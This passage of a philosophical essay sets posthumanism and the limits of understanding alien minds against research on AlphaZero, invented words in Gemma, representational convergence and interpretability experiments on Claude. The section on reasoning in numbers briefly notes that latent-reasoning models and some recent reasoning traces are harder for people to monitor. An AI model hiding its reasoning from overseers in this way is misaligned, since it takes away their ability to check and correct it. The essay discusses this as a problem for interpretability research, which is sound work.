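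Roden has since put more weight on what we can't know in advance. The introduction to *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*, a conversation about his later work (Konior and Roden 2020), quotes his remark that "we have no transcendental access to this 'doll space' prior to making it". By "transcendental access" he means knowledge gained by working out what any agent must be like, so the remark restates his unbounded posthumanism. It leaves open whether some posthumans would be radical aliens, much as his 2010 view did.

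## Experience unlike human experience

Someone who could predict everything a hyperplastic agent did and explain how it worked might still not know whether it felt anything. Interpretation wouldn't settle the question either, since we can often tell what a creature wants without knowing what its experience is like. Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) is the best-known statement of this problem.

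Nagel counted a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Bats are mammals, so he assumed his readers would accept that they have experience. But most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks and detect the echoes. From these they can judge the distance, size, shape and movement of things roughly as well as we can by sight. Nagel saw no reason to think perceiving by sonar feels like seeing, hearing or anything else in human experience.

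Nagel argued that if you imagined having webbed arms and catching insects in your mouth at dusk, you would at best learn what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. When you imagine an experience, you can only add to, take away from or rearrange experiences you have had, and none of yours involve a bat's sonar. Even if you were slowly turning into a bat, you couldn't imagine beforehand what your later experiences would be like.

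This argument concerns imagination. Nagel thought we could still use bats' behaviour and anatomy to form a "schematic" conception of their experience, which includes some kind of pain, fear and hunger. He also thought that understanding comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane and listening for echoes, and anyone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. But Nagel could not grasp the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, even though both were human.

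The difficulty of understanding another creature's experience depends on how alike the two creatures are, and it can arise between two humans. Nagel wrote that the limits of "our nature" might permanently deny us an understanding of some experiences, but this could be true of human nature in the weak sense. A child who grew up with a sonar implant would still be human, but she might understand bats much better than her parents do.

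Nagel also denied that an experience must be unreal if we can't conceive of it. He imagined Martians who tried and failed to work out what it is like to be human. If they concluded that humans have no definite experience, we would know they were wrong because we have that experience. We could make the same mistake about a posthuman whose experience we couldn't imagine. But the example doesn't give us any reason to think that a particular posthuman has experience.

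### Describing an experience to those who can't have it

Nagel ended his essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences to beings who could never have them, without asking them to imagine anything. He suggested starting with people who have been blind from birth. Telling them that red is like the sound of a trumpet is little use, but he thought the structure of perception might be easier to convey. For example, a blind woman can learn that orange looks more like red than like green. With enough facts like this, she could predict which of two scarves a sighted friend would choose as the better match for a coat. Nagel expected that such descriptions would always leave something out.

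Nagel later complained that people had misread him as saying that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. Donald Griffin and other scientists had since learned a good deal about the experiences of bats, and Nagel considered this the kind of knowledge he had proposed to look for. According to *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism* (2021), the project would also require people to revise their everyday psychology so that they could think about their own experience in a more detached way.

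An observer could apply the method to the engineers who think in shifting images, finding out which images they confuse and which they find most alike, and so map the differences that matter to them. However, a digital camera also distinguishes colours, and a map of those colours would not describe an experience, because a camera presumably has none. We have other grounds for thinking that bats are conscious, such as how closely they are related to us. Without similar grounds for a posthuman, we might describe the structure of its perception in great detail and still not know whether we were describing an experience.

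### What any experience of a world might need

Objective phenomenology has to start from facts about a particular kind of creature. Philosophers influenced by Kant have claimed that reflecting on our own experience can tell us something about every possible experience of a world.

Kant argued that such experience requires more than a series of sensations. If you walk around a house, you see the front, then a side, then the back. To experience these as views of a single house, you have to connect them over time, and they must all belong to one subject who could recognise them as her own. If three strangers each saw one side of the house and never spoke to each other, none of them would have experienced the whole walk.

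Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, examined the role of time in experience. Roden's *Nature's Dark Domain* describes his account of hearing a melody. When you hear the third note, the second has already stopped, but you still hear the third as following it, and you expect another to come. Husserl called your awareness of the present note a "primal impression", your continuing awareness of the note just past "retention" and your expectation of the next "protention". Without retention and protention, you would hear individual notes but no melody. Husserl thought the same structure lets us experience a table as one lasting thing while its appearance changes.

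If Kant and Husserl are right, anything that experiences a world has a flow of time and a unified subject, even if it is made of gas or silicon. This would be bounded posthumanism about experience rather than reasoning. We would know something about the form of a posthuman's experience before meeting it, though perhaps not much else about that experience. A bat presumably meets both conditions, and we still don't know what perceiving by sonar is like. The argument also covers only beings that experience a world of objects. If an octopus's severed arm felt a brief pain and nothing else, the two conditions might not apply to it.

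### Experiences that we have but don't understand

Roden objects that reflection is a poor guide even to human experience. He calls a feature of experience "dark" if having it gives you little or no understanding of what it is. A dark feature can still affect what you feel or do, and scientists may be able to study it, but you can't find out about it just by paying attention to your experience.

Roden's simplest example is fine shades of colour. If you put two very similar reds side by side, you can see that they differ, but if you later see only one of them, you can't tell which it is. He cites an estimate that people can distinguish around ten million colours, though they have only about thirty words for them. Similarly, listeners can detect more than a thousand differences in frequency, but even trained musicians can name far fewer intervals, and they often miss tuning errors about as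 large as the smallest difference an average listener can hear. You therefore experience a particular shade or pitch without acquiring any concept that would let you recognise it again.

People can also overestimate how much they experience. The psychologist George Sperling showed volunteers twelve letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all or nearly all of them, but could identify only about four. They may have seen all twelve clearly and forgotten most of them at once, or their experience may have been vaguer than they believed, and they knew only that there had been a full set of characters. They couldn't tell which by thinking harder about what they had seen.

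The philosopher Alva Noë's account of perception suggests a reply. You can pick out shades you have no names for with a phrase such as "all blues lighter than this one", so your concepts may cover your experience after all. Roden answers that this works only for qualities that fall into a neat order, which many sounds do not. He took eight seconds of *Concret PH*, a piece by the composer Iannis Xenakis made up of countless tiny sounds, and compared them with the first second repeated eight times. He suspects that most listeners could tell which version was the loop from its obvious repetition. But they couldn't say what the loop left out, or recognise it elsewhere in the piece.

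These examples don't refute Kant or Husserl, since nobody claims that every possible mind must see particular shades of red. Roden's argument about time is more important. Husserl needed experience to flow continuously, without gaps. Any stretch of experience, however short, must then contain shorter stretches with the same threefold structure. No one could check this by reflection, because that would mean examining ever smaller intervals without end. A film looks continuous though it consists of still pictures, and our experience might likewise seem continuous only because we fail to notice the gaps.

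Roden concludes that Husserl faces a dilemma. If our experience of time contains only what we can notice in it, it may not be rich enough to explain how we experience lasting objects. If it has the richer structure that Husserl described, we can't know this by reflection, and scientists would have to investigate that structure instead.

The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that experience must be continuous. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that nobody could hear a melody without somehow retaining the earlier notes. That seems true of any possible listener, and it doesn't depend on whether time is infinitely divisible. But we can learn very little about posthumans from it. A posthuman might take in a whole symphony at once, as we take in a painting, and still distinguish the earlier notes from the later ones. It would satisfy the weaker claim without experiencing anything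 we would call a flow of time.

### A phenomenologist's reply

In *Phenomenology and Naturalism*, a review of the book in which Roden's essay appeared, the philosopher Evan Thompson (2014) accepted that introspection can't reach some features of experience. But he thought phenomenologists could still provide new concepts and models for understanding nature, as well as collect data about the features introspection does reach. Roden (2014), in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena*, replied that he had never denied this, and had argued only that reflection can't give "future proof" grounds for claims about what all experience must be like. This reply is fair, since a model can help us understand human experience and still be false of posthumans.

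The philosopher Dan Zahavi offers a better defence. In *Naturalized Phenomenology* (2013), he welcomed some ways of combining phenomenology and science but criticised another. As Thompson explains, Zahavi objected that treating consciousness only as something for scientists to explain ignores its role in making objective knowledge possible. For example, a psychologist who tests colour vision has to recognise her charts as the same from one trial to the next, and to connect today's results with yesterday's. If she claimed that human experience had no temporal structure, she would still be relying on that structure in her own work. Temporal structure could therefore be a condition of knowledge even though nobody can examine its finer details.

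This is a good reason to doubt that an experiment will show that human experience lacks any such structure. But it doesn't establish what every experience must be like, because a being could have experiences without doing science or knowing anything about objects. The psychologist's example also shows only that an inquirer has to keep track of things over time. A machine might do that by storing records, and whether it would also need a flow of experience is the question in dispute.

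The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposes a compromise in which phenomenologists tell us what it is to be an agent or a thinker, and cognitive scientists discover the mechanisms that make it possible. He allows each side to correct the other, and accepts that the conditions for human thought may vary with history and culture. Roden answers that if scientific findings can overturn claims about what thinking requires, those claims can't guarantee anything about minds that nobody has studied. Wheeler's openness to correction makes his view more plausible than Husserl's, but defenders of bounded posthumanism need that guarantee.

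### Experience without a subject

Kant's other condition was a unified subject. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks there are no selves, only models of selves that brains construct. An animal can't move well unless its brain keeps track of where its limbs are, what it needs and what it is about to do. The human brain combines such information into a single model, and we don't notice that it is a model, much as we don't notice a clean window we look through. We therefore believe someone inside us owns our experiences.

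The rubber-hand illusion makes this idea easier to accept. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, puts a rubber hand in front of her and strokes both at the same time. Many volunteers begin to feel the strokes on the rubber hand and to feel that it belongs to them. The brain's model of the body has evidently changed to include the rubber hand.

Roden reports Metzinger's view that human experience is centred on a self because our senses and muscles all belong to a single organism. Other kinds of being might have experiences without such a centre. Metzinger mentions conscious clouds of gas in interstellar space, but a posthuman swarm of many moving processors is more relevant to Roden's subject. For instance, ten thousand small robots spread over the sea floor might share all their information. The swarm could register a warm current in the north and a collision in the south, but it would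 have no central body from which to perceive them.

The swarm could have a self even though it is spread out. To look after itself, it would probably need to track how many robots it had lost and how much power was left, and this information could form a self-model with no single location. Metzinger's suggestion therefore applies best to systems that have experiences but never represent themselves as owning them.

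It is also unclear whether such experiences are possible. Nagel's definition requires that there be something it is like for the creature, which seems to require someone who has the experience. A defender of Metzinger could say that the experience need only occur in the creature, and that human brains usually add the feeling of owning it. Some meditators say they have lost all sense of self, but this is weak evidence for that view because they have a self-model again by the time they describe what happened. Kant's argument shows that something must connect the views of the house, but that might be a process in the brain or the swarm that doesn't represent a subject.

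### Lives that belong to nobody

Experience without a subject would be hard to fit into our moral thinking. Roden points out that liberals place great value on autonomy, which the philosopher John Rawls described as the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. An autonomous person can look at her own desires and ask whether she wants to keep them. A swarm with no idea of itself couldn't ask this, however well it solved other problems. It might have a great deal of what Roden calls functional autonomy but still lack the autonomy Rawls described.

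The idea of a life going well raises a similar difficulty. It can be reasonable to have a painful filling today to avoid toothache next month, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. If the swarm felt pain in the north and relief in the south, we couldn't say that anyone had been compensated. Nor could we say that one individual had suffered for the sake of another, since that would require two subjects. We wouldn't know whether to count the swarm as one life, ten thousand lives or none.

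If something in the swarm hurt, that would still seem to be a reason to stop the pain, whether or not the pain belonged to anyone. Some of our moral concepts could therefore apply to such a being even if autonomy and a good life did not. In practice, it would be hard to find out whether the swarm was in pain, because it probably couldn't tell us.

### Shanahan on exotic consciousness

Nagel assumed that there are facts about what alien experiences are like, even if we can never discover them. Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence and philosophy at Imperial College London, rejects this assumption. His paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) uses the term "conscious exotica" for conscious beings extremely different from any living thing on Earth. Shanahan follows Wittgenstein, who argued that a word for a purely private sensation could have no use, because nobody could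 tell whether a speaker was using it correctly. He concludes that our words about consciousness have meaning only through their connection with public things such as behaviour, bodies and brains.

On this view, we decide how to speak about an unfamiliar creature by getting to know it in a shared world. Shanahan's example is the octopus. A scientific report for the British government used eight criteria for sentience and found with high confidence that octopuses met seven. Divers and philosophers who had spent years watching octopuses also described how curious and playful they seemed. In 2022, Parliament passed a law that recognised octopuses as sentient. Shanahan notes that this change didn't require anyone to enter the mind of an octopus.

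Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, applies the same approach to much stranger cases. He imagines charting every possible mind by how human-like it is and how great its capacity for consciousness is. One corner is for beings that are highly conscious and not at all like humans. Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability" and thinks it is empty. If something behaved in very complex ways but we couldn't make sense of it, or even find a way to interact with it, he would put it next to a brick on the chart. He means that our concept of consciousness couldn't be applied to it, not that we would have discovered that it lacks consciousness.

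Nagel's example of the Martians is a strong objection to this. Suppose the Martians found human behaviour impossible to understand and put us next to the brick on their own chart. We would know that they had missed something, whatever rules governed their language. Shanahan could reply that we say this in our language, which we learned from other people whose behaviour we understand. That is true, but it explains how we came to say it and gives us no reason to doubt it. His approach is more convincing as an account of when we are entitled to call something conscious than of which things are conscious.

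Shanahan's main example in the 2025 paper is a simple chatbot built on a large language model, without tools, images or a memory of earlier conversations. It has no body through which it perceives and acts in a lasting world. The model produces each small piece of text, called a token, in a separate computation, and its operators could pause it between two tokens for as long as they liked without affecting what it wrote. Animals can't stop in this way. A mouse whose brain paused while a cat was chasing it would be caught.

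Shanahan advises against inferring that the chatbot's experience, if it had any, would be a series of isolated flashes. The psychologist William James compared such a consciousness to the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up one point and leaves everything else dark. Each token the model produces depends on the whole conversation so far, and the model has been trained to predict what comes next. Nothing in its design rules out an awareness of what has just happened and what is about to happen, the two things Husserl added to the present moment.

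The example doesn't show that chatbots have experiences, and Shanahan says he is aiming for a kind of poetic truth rather than a literal one. It does help separate two ideas that are easy to confuse in Husserl's account, because a process could run in separate steps, a week apart, while each step carried information about the past and expectations about the future. If such a process produced experience, the experience might seem to flow without a break, and whoever had it couldn't discover the gaps by reflecting on it.

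The idea of an owner of experience is just as hard to apply. In the 2024 paper, Shanahan argues that at each point in a conversation, many characters would fit what a chatbot has said so far, so it doesn't play one fixed character. A user can also go back to an earlier point and get a different continuation. If there were experience here, we couldn't easily say whether it belonged to one of the characters, to all of them or to the model that generates them. Shanahan finds that attempts to describe such a self lead to something like the Buddhist idea of emptiness, and he hopes they will weaken our confidence that humans have the kind of self we usually imagine.

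## What present AI systems show

Nobody can yet say whether a chatbot has experiences, but other kinds of understanding are easier to test on existing systems. Engineers can record everything that happens inside a program, rerun it from the same point and change one part to see what difference that makes, which nobody can do with an octopus. Some programs are also better than any human at a particular task, so we can ask whether people can learn what the program does differently.

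### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and soon played better than any human. Players have picked up ideas from its games, but they tend to notice what their own training has prepared them to notice. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lacked and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

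AlphaZero combines a neural network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find such directions, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. Call the direction v, the numbers for the position at step t of the preferred line z⁺ₜ, and the numbers at the same step of a worse line z⁻ₜ. They required that

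v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. Whatever v stands for must then be at least as strong throughout the preferred line. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero was trying to avoid. Among the directions that met these conditions, they looked for one with few non-zero entries, to keep the concept simple.

Researchers looking for new chess concepts in AlphaZero had some reason to expect them. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games along 7,857. The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move, because ideas the program learned late were more likely to be ones people had missed.

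Many of the directions they found stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared its progress with the progress it made when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the second, they tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those left.

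Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied them alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

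| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, although the detour seems to give Black a free move. Because of that weakness, White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later and still stand better, whereas the sacrifice would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play and two afterwards.

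The players became better at predicting AlphaZero and, to some extent, at interpreting it, since they could explain the purpose of many of its moves. One said that a queen move, which he called "not natural", stopped an enemy knight and prepared a pawn advance. The players learned nothing about the mechanism that produced the moves. Their interpretation was also incomplete. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so a player could see the point of each plan without being able to say what idea connected the plans.

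Four people and eleven extra correct answers can't establish much. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They think experienced grandmasters are less prone to this because such players look for unusual ideas anyway. Having other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games would have addressed the problem better. The study included a comparison of this kind for the program that acted as a student, but not for the human students.

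The study also selected concepts that a weaker program could learn, so its results don't show whether people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. Nor do they show that people couldn't learn the rejected candidates, since many of those were probably familiar or useless. Chess also makes interpretation unusually easy, because the grandmasters knew the rules, could see the whole board and knew that AlphaZero played to win. Someone trying to interpret a posthuman might have no equivalent knowledge.

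### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without having names for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will usually need names. Their premise is that humans and machines classify the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether a piece of text was positive or negative, and they called it a "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to exactly what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind researchers that they still have to find out how the two differ.

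"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" considers the objection that a long enough description in ordinary words would make new words unnecessary. It accepts that such a description may exist for any machine concept, but points out that without the word "house", you would have to describe a house every time you mentioned one, and you couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good case for new words, but it doesn't establish the claim in the title. If an ordinary description exists, existing vocabulary can express the concept, and a new word makes it easier to use. The word would be essential only if the description was too long for anyone to follow.

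To test their proposal, Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model made by Google. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each new word, until including the word in a request produced the responses they wanted. One word stood for variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Its guesses varied much more when the request included the new word. Another new word got Gemma to write longer answers when asked.

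Those two words conveyed human concepts to the model. A third was supposed to do the reverse and capture what Gemma "thinks" is a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each of many requests, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma answered effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense. When asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. It gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. This showed that Gemma rated refusals poorly, but that is a small discovery that the researchers could state in plain English.

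*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports a follow-up in which researchers asked models what the invented words meant. They had trained one word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the numbers that represent the ordinary word "single". They then gave the model a questionnaire about answers of this kind, and a second model's summary of the replies made clear that the answers would be wrong. This is a promising way to get a description that nobody has written in advance, but the researchers already knew what the word was supposed to do. A harder test would use a behaviour that nobody could describe, and check whether the model's account helped people predict new cases.

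A new word can also be useful to people who don't understand it. Someone could put the word for Gemma's idea of a good answer into every request and get the results she wanted without knowing what the word referred to. She would have some control over the model and could predict a little of its behaviour.

### Whether different systems come to agree

Hewitt and colleagues expect human and machine concepts to differ more as machines surpass human abilities. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, suggests the opposite. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that as models grow and improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. This should happen even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. If the hypothesis also held for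 minds in general, a future mind might be less foreign than its construction would suggest.

One way to test the hypothesis is to give a thousand photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, you list the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model and count how many items appear on both lists. If a sheep's nearest neighbours are goats and cows in both models, the models agree locally. A stricter test compares all the distances at once, checking, for example, whether the sheep is twice as far from a teapot as from a dog in both models.

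Large models can score well on such tests by luck, because they have many layers and researchers often report the pair that matches best. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by measuring how high scores go when the items are shuffled so that any match is accidental. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the tendency of bigger models to agree more on the overall arrangement of items, but bigger models still agreed more on which items are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend in overall arrangement because of how it treats the best-matching layers, and they regard agreement on that arrangement as an open question.

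Other researchers doubt that learning about the world produces the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, untrained models with random settings scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. On this measure, training made the models less alike, and much of their resemblance came from their similar designs. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measured similarity could be a spurious correlation, and that we need to know how a system uses a representation before we can say what it represents.

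*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, though it finds no consensus about what the systems are converging on. The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that different systems agree about which things are similar. This could help with interpretation, because once researchers had identified a few of a system's concepts, they could guess which others it represents as similar. They would still not know why the system chose one action over another, since two minds could agree that sheep are like goats and have very different reasons for what they do with either.

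### Unspoken words in a language model

To find out how a model uses its representations, researchers have to change them and observe the results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports such experiments on several versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude passes its input through many layers of calculation before producing each word or part of a word. The researchers looked for internal states that correspond to words the model might output but has not.

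The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the state of a middle layer would affect the model's tendency to produce a given word, either immediately or later on. It averages this effect over a thousand texts so that the result reflects what the state disposes the model to say, whatever the topic. This gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The strongest directions at a particular moment give a short list of words that the model is, in a sense, ready to use.

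One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was on the list for the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest model and 70 per cent on each of two larger ones. When a model had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers.

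The same replacement can change a model's answers to different kinds of question. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

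These word-like states account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, yet they seem to matter a great deal for what it can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They separated the model's representation of each item into a word-like part and the rest, then replaced one of the two parts with the same part from a different item. When they replaced the word-like part, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

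Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to the one described by global workspace theory, in which information becomes available for reasoning and speech when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they questioned the researchers during the work and that the report changed partly in response. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on a publicly available model and agrees that the results settle nothing about experience.

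The experiments provide a real but partial understanding of a mechanism, because the researchers know which internal state leads to an answer and can predict what will happen if they change it. But the lens can find only what the model's vocabulary has a word for, and in its basic form only single words or parts of words. If the model had a concept that no human word expressed, the lens might show a few loosely related words or nothing intelligible, so we can't infer from its success how many such concepts there are. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's word lists are mostly meaningless.

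What the lens misses can be ordinary. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place even though no number appeared on the lens's list, much as typists know when to start a new line without counting letters. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and changing them changed Claude's answer.

### From words to beliefs

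A list containing "spider" does not show whether the model believes that the animal is a spider, suspects it, or has considered and rejected the idea. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes, because these are the main way we explain what people do and are likely to be central to explaining AI as well. One of the main challenges he sets is "thought logging", building a tool that records all the relevant attitudes in a system as they change. A travel assistant's log might contain "believes that the Lima flight is full" followed by "wants to find another route".

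Chalmers reviews several ways of making such a log. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal states whether some property is present. They can use a program called a sparse autoencoder to break those states into many parts, only a few of which are active at once, and try to label each part. They can also read the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Only this last method directly yields sentences, but the written reasoning may not be what the model based its answer on. Chalmers also considers philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content.

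An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how hard it could be to fill in a log. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

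We could say that the altered model believed the passage was French, because it said so and reasoned accordingly, or that it believed the passage was Spanish, because it wrote as if it were. If a person did this, we might look for a brain injury or suspect a joke. We can explain the model's behaviour without choosing between the two beliefs, by saying that some processes used the altered state and others did not. The case is artificial, since nobody had altered the model in normal use, but it suggests that we could understand a system's internal states clearly even where our ordinary talk of belief fits them badly.

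A log would face another difficulty if no human language could express the right entries. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the contents of AI states could be alien to us. One reason is that what a concept applies to seems to depend partly on how it was acquired and what it is used for, and AI systems acquire and use concepts very differently from humans. A program that a wine merchant uses to predict returns might group corked reds with bottles that have torn labels and anything ordered late on a Friday. No language has a word for that group, and the program might respond to thousands of groups like it.

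Contents can be more or less alien. The merchant's category is alien only in lacking a name, since anyone who reads the list can understand it. If the list ran to a million conditions, nobody could keep it in mind, though a person might still learn to recognise members of the category from examples. The grandmasters did something like this with ideas that nobody could put into words. The argument gives us good reason to expect contents that our languages do not express, which is a much weaker claim than that there will be contents no human could grasp.

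### Reasoning in numbers

When a language model writes out its reasoning, it repeatedly turns an internal state of thousands of numbers into a single word or part of a word, then continues from the text it has written. Researchers have built experimental models that skip this conversion for some steps and feed the internal state straight back in. These models can keep information that a single word would lose, but they leave fewer written steps to read. Even written reasoning may not remain a reliable guide. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

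These models are the closest existing systems to Roden's imagined thinkers who use images without symbols, but they aren't very close, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Anyone can therefore copy an internal state exactly, which would be impossible in a truly continuous medium, though it is hard to know what the copy means. Claude's arithmetic shows that a step can be readable even if the model never writes it down, so working in numbers doesn't by itself hide a system's reasoning.

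However, that method relies on a connection between internal states and words. Claude constantly has to turn its states into text, which favors states that lead easily to words. This pressure would be weaker in a model that went through hundreds of internal steps before producing any text. Its intermediate states might stop corresponding to words, even if its final answer was in perfect English. Researchers could then look for other regularities, as Schut and colleagues did in AlphaZero, but they could no longer read off a list of words.

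### What human text may explain

Language models may be intelligible mainly because they learned from human writing. That writing is full of human categories, explanations and habits of argument, and a program that predicts it well will probably represent many of the same things. This would help explain why a model trained on what people write about spiders has an internal state that leads to the word "spider". The same problem affects research on convergence between models. Image models learn from photographs, but people chose what to photograph, usually things they had words for. Two models could therefore agree because both reflect human interests, and their agreement would be little evidence about a mind that developed without us.

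AlphaZero is a better test in this respect because it had no human games to learn from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, though none of these concepts was in the network at the start. Something other than human data can therefore make a system's concepts resemble ours.

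AlphaZero probably shares some concepts with human players because both face the same task. A player who cannot answer an attack on the king loses, so any strong player, human or machine, needs some way to tell whether the king is safe. This gives some support to the hope that minds with similar problems will arrive at similar concepts. A future system that had to find energy and avoid damage might have concepts of fuel and danger that we could recognise. There is much less reason to expect other concepts to be shared, and even AlphaZero's play included plans that world champions found unnatural.

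Chess also has a human element, since people invented the game and chose winning as AlphaZero's goal. Most work on convergence has compared models of still pictures and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to test the hypothesis on models that predict the effects of actions. A stronger test of human understanding would need a system that had learned without human data and worked on problems no human had set. Researchers would then have to work out the system's goal as well as its methods, whereas those who studied AlphaZero already knew it was playing to win.

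## What can be known about minds before they exist

Researchers could study AlphaZero and Claude by recording what happened inside them and running tests on them, but nobody can do that with a mind that doesn't exist yet. The idea of a human essence is attractive partly because it might let people say something about posthumans before any exist.

### Describing posthumans by what they lack

The apophatic method would start with a list of essential human traits and describe each kind of posthuman by the trait it had lost. If the list were complete and correct, anything that ceased to be human would have lost at least one trait on it.

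In Roden's example, an essentialist holds that humans are necessarily moral persons, able to deliberate and to direct their own lives, so losing those abilities would be one sure way to become posthuman. If Rawls was right that only persons are sources of moral value, descendants who lost them would also have lost their unconditional moral status. We could conclude that the change was for the worse without meeting any of these descendants.

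Knowing which human traits a posthuman lacks would leave us knowing little about what it is like. A stone, an oyster and a pocket calculator all lack the ability to deliberate, but they have little else in common. If we knew that a posthuman lacked this ability too, we still wouldn't know whether it resembled any of them. A list of ten traits allows 1,023 combinations of losses, and each leaves open what the beings have gained. We would need to know the gains as well to judge whether a change is for the worse.

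The Borg, a race of villains in *Star Trek*, show the limits of the apophatic method, which is to describe non-human minds by subtracting human capacities. Each Borg drone has lost the power to reflect and act for itself, but the Collective that the drones form has great intelligence and technical skill. We would describe the drones correctly by subtraction but learn nothing about the Collective. Adding to human capacities would hardly help, because we could imagine beings with longer lives and better memories, but not beings with a capacity for which we have no concept.

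### Learning by letting the process run

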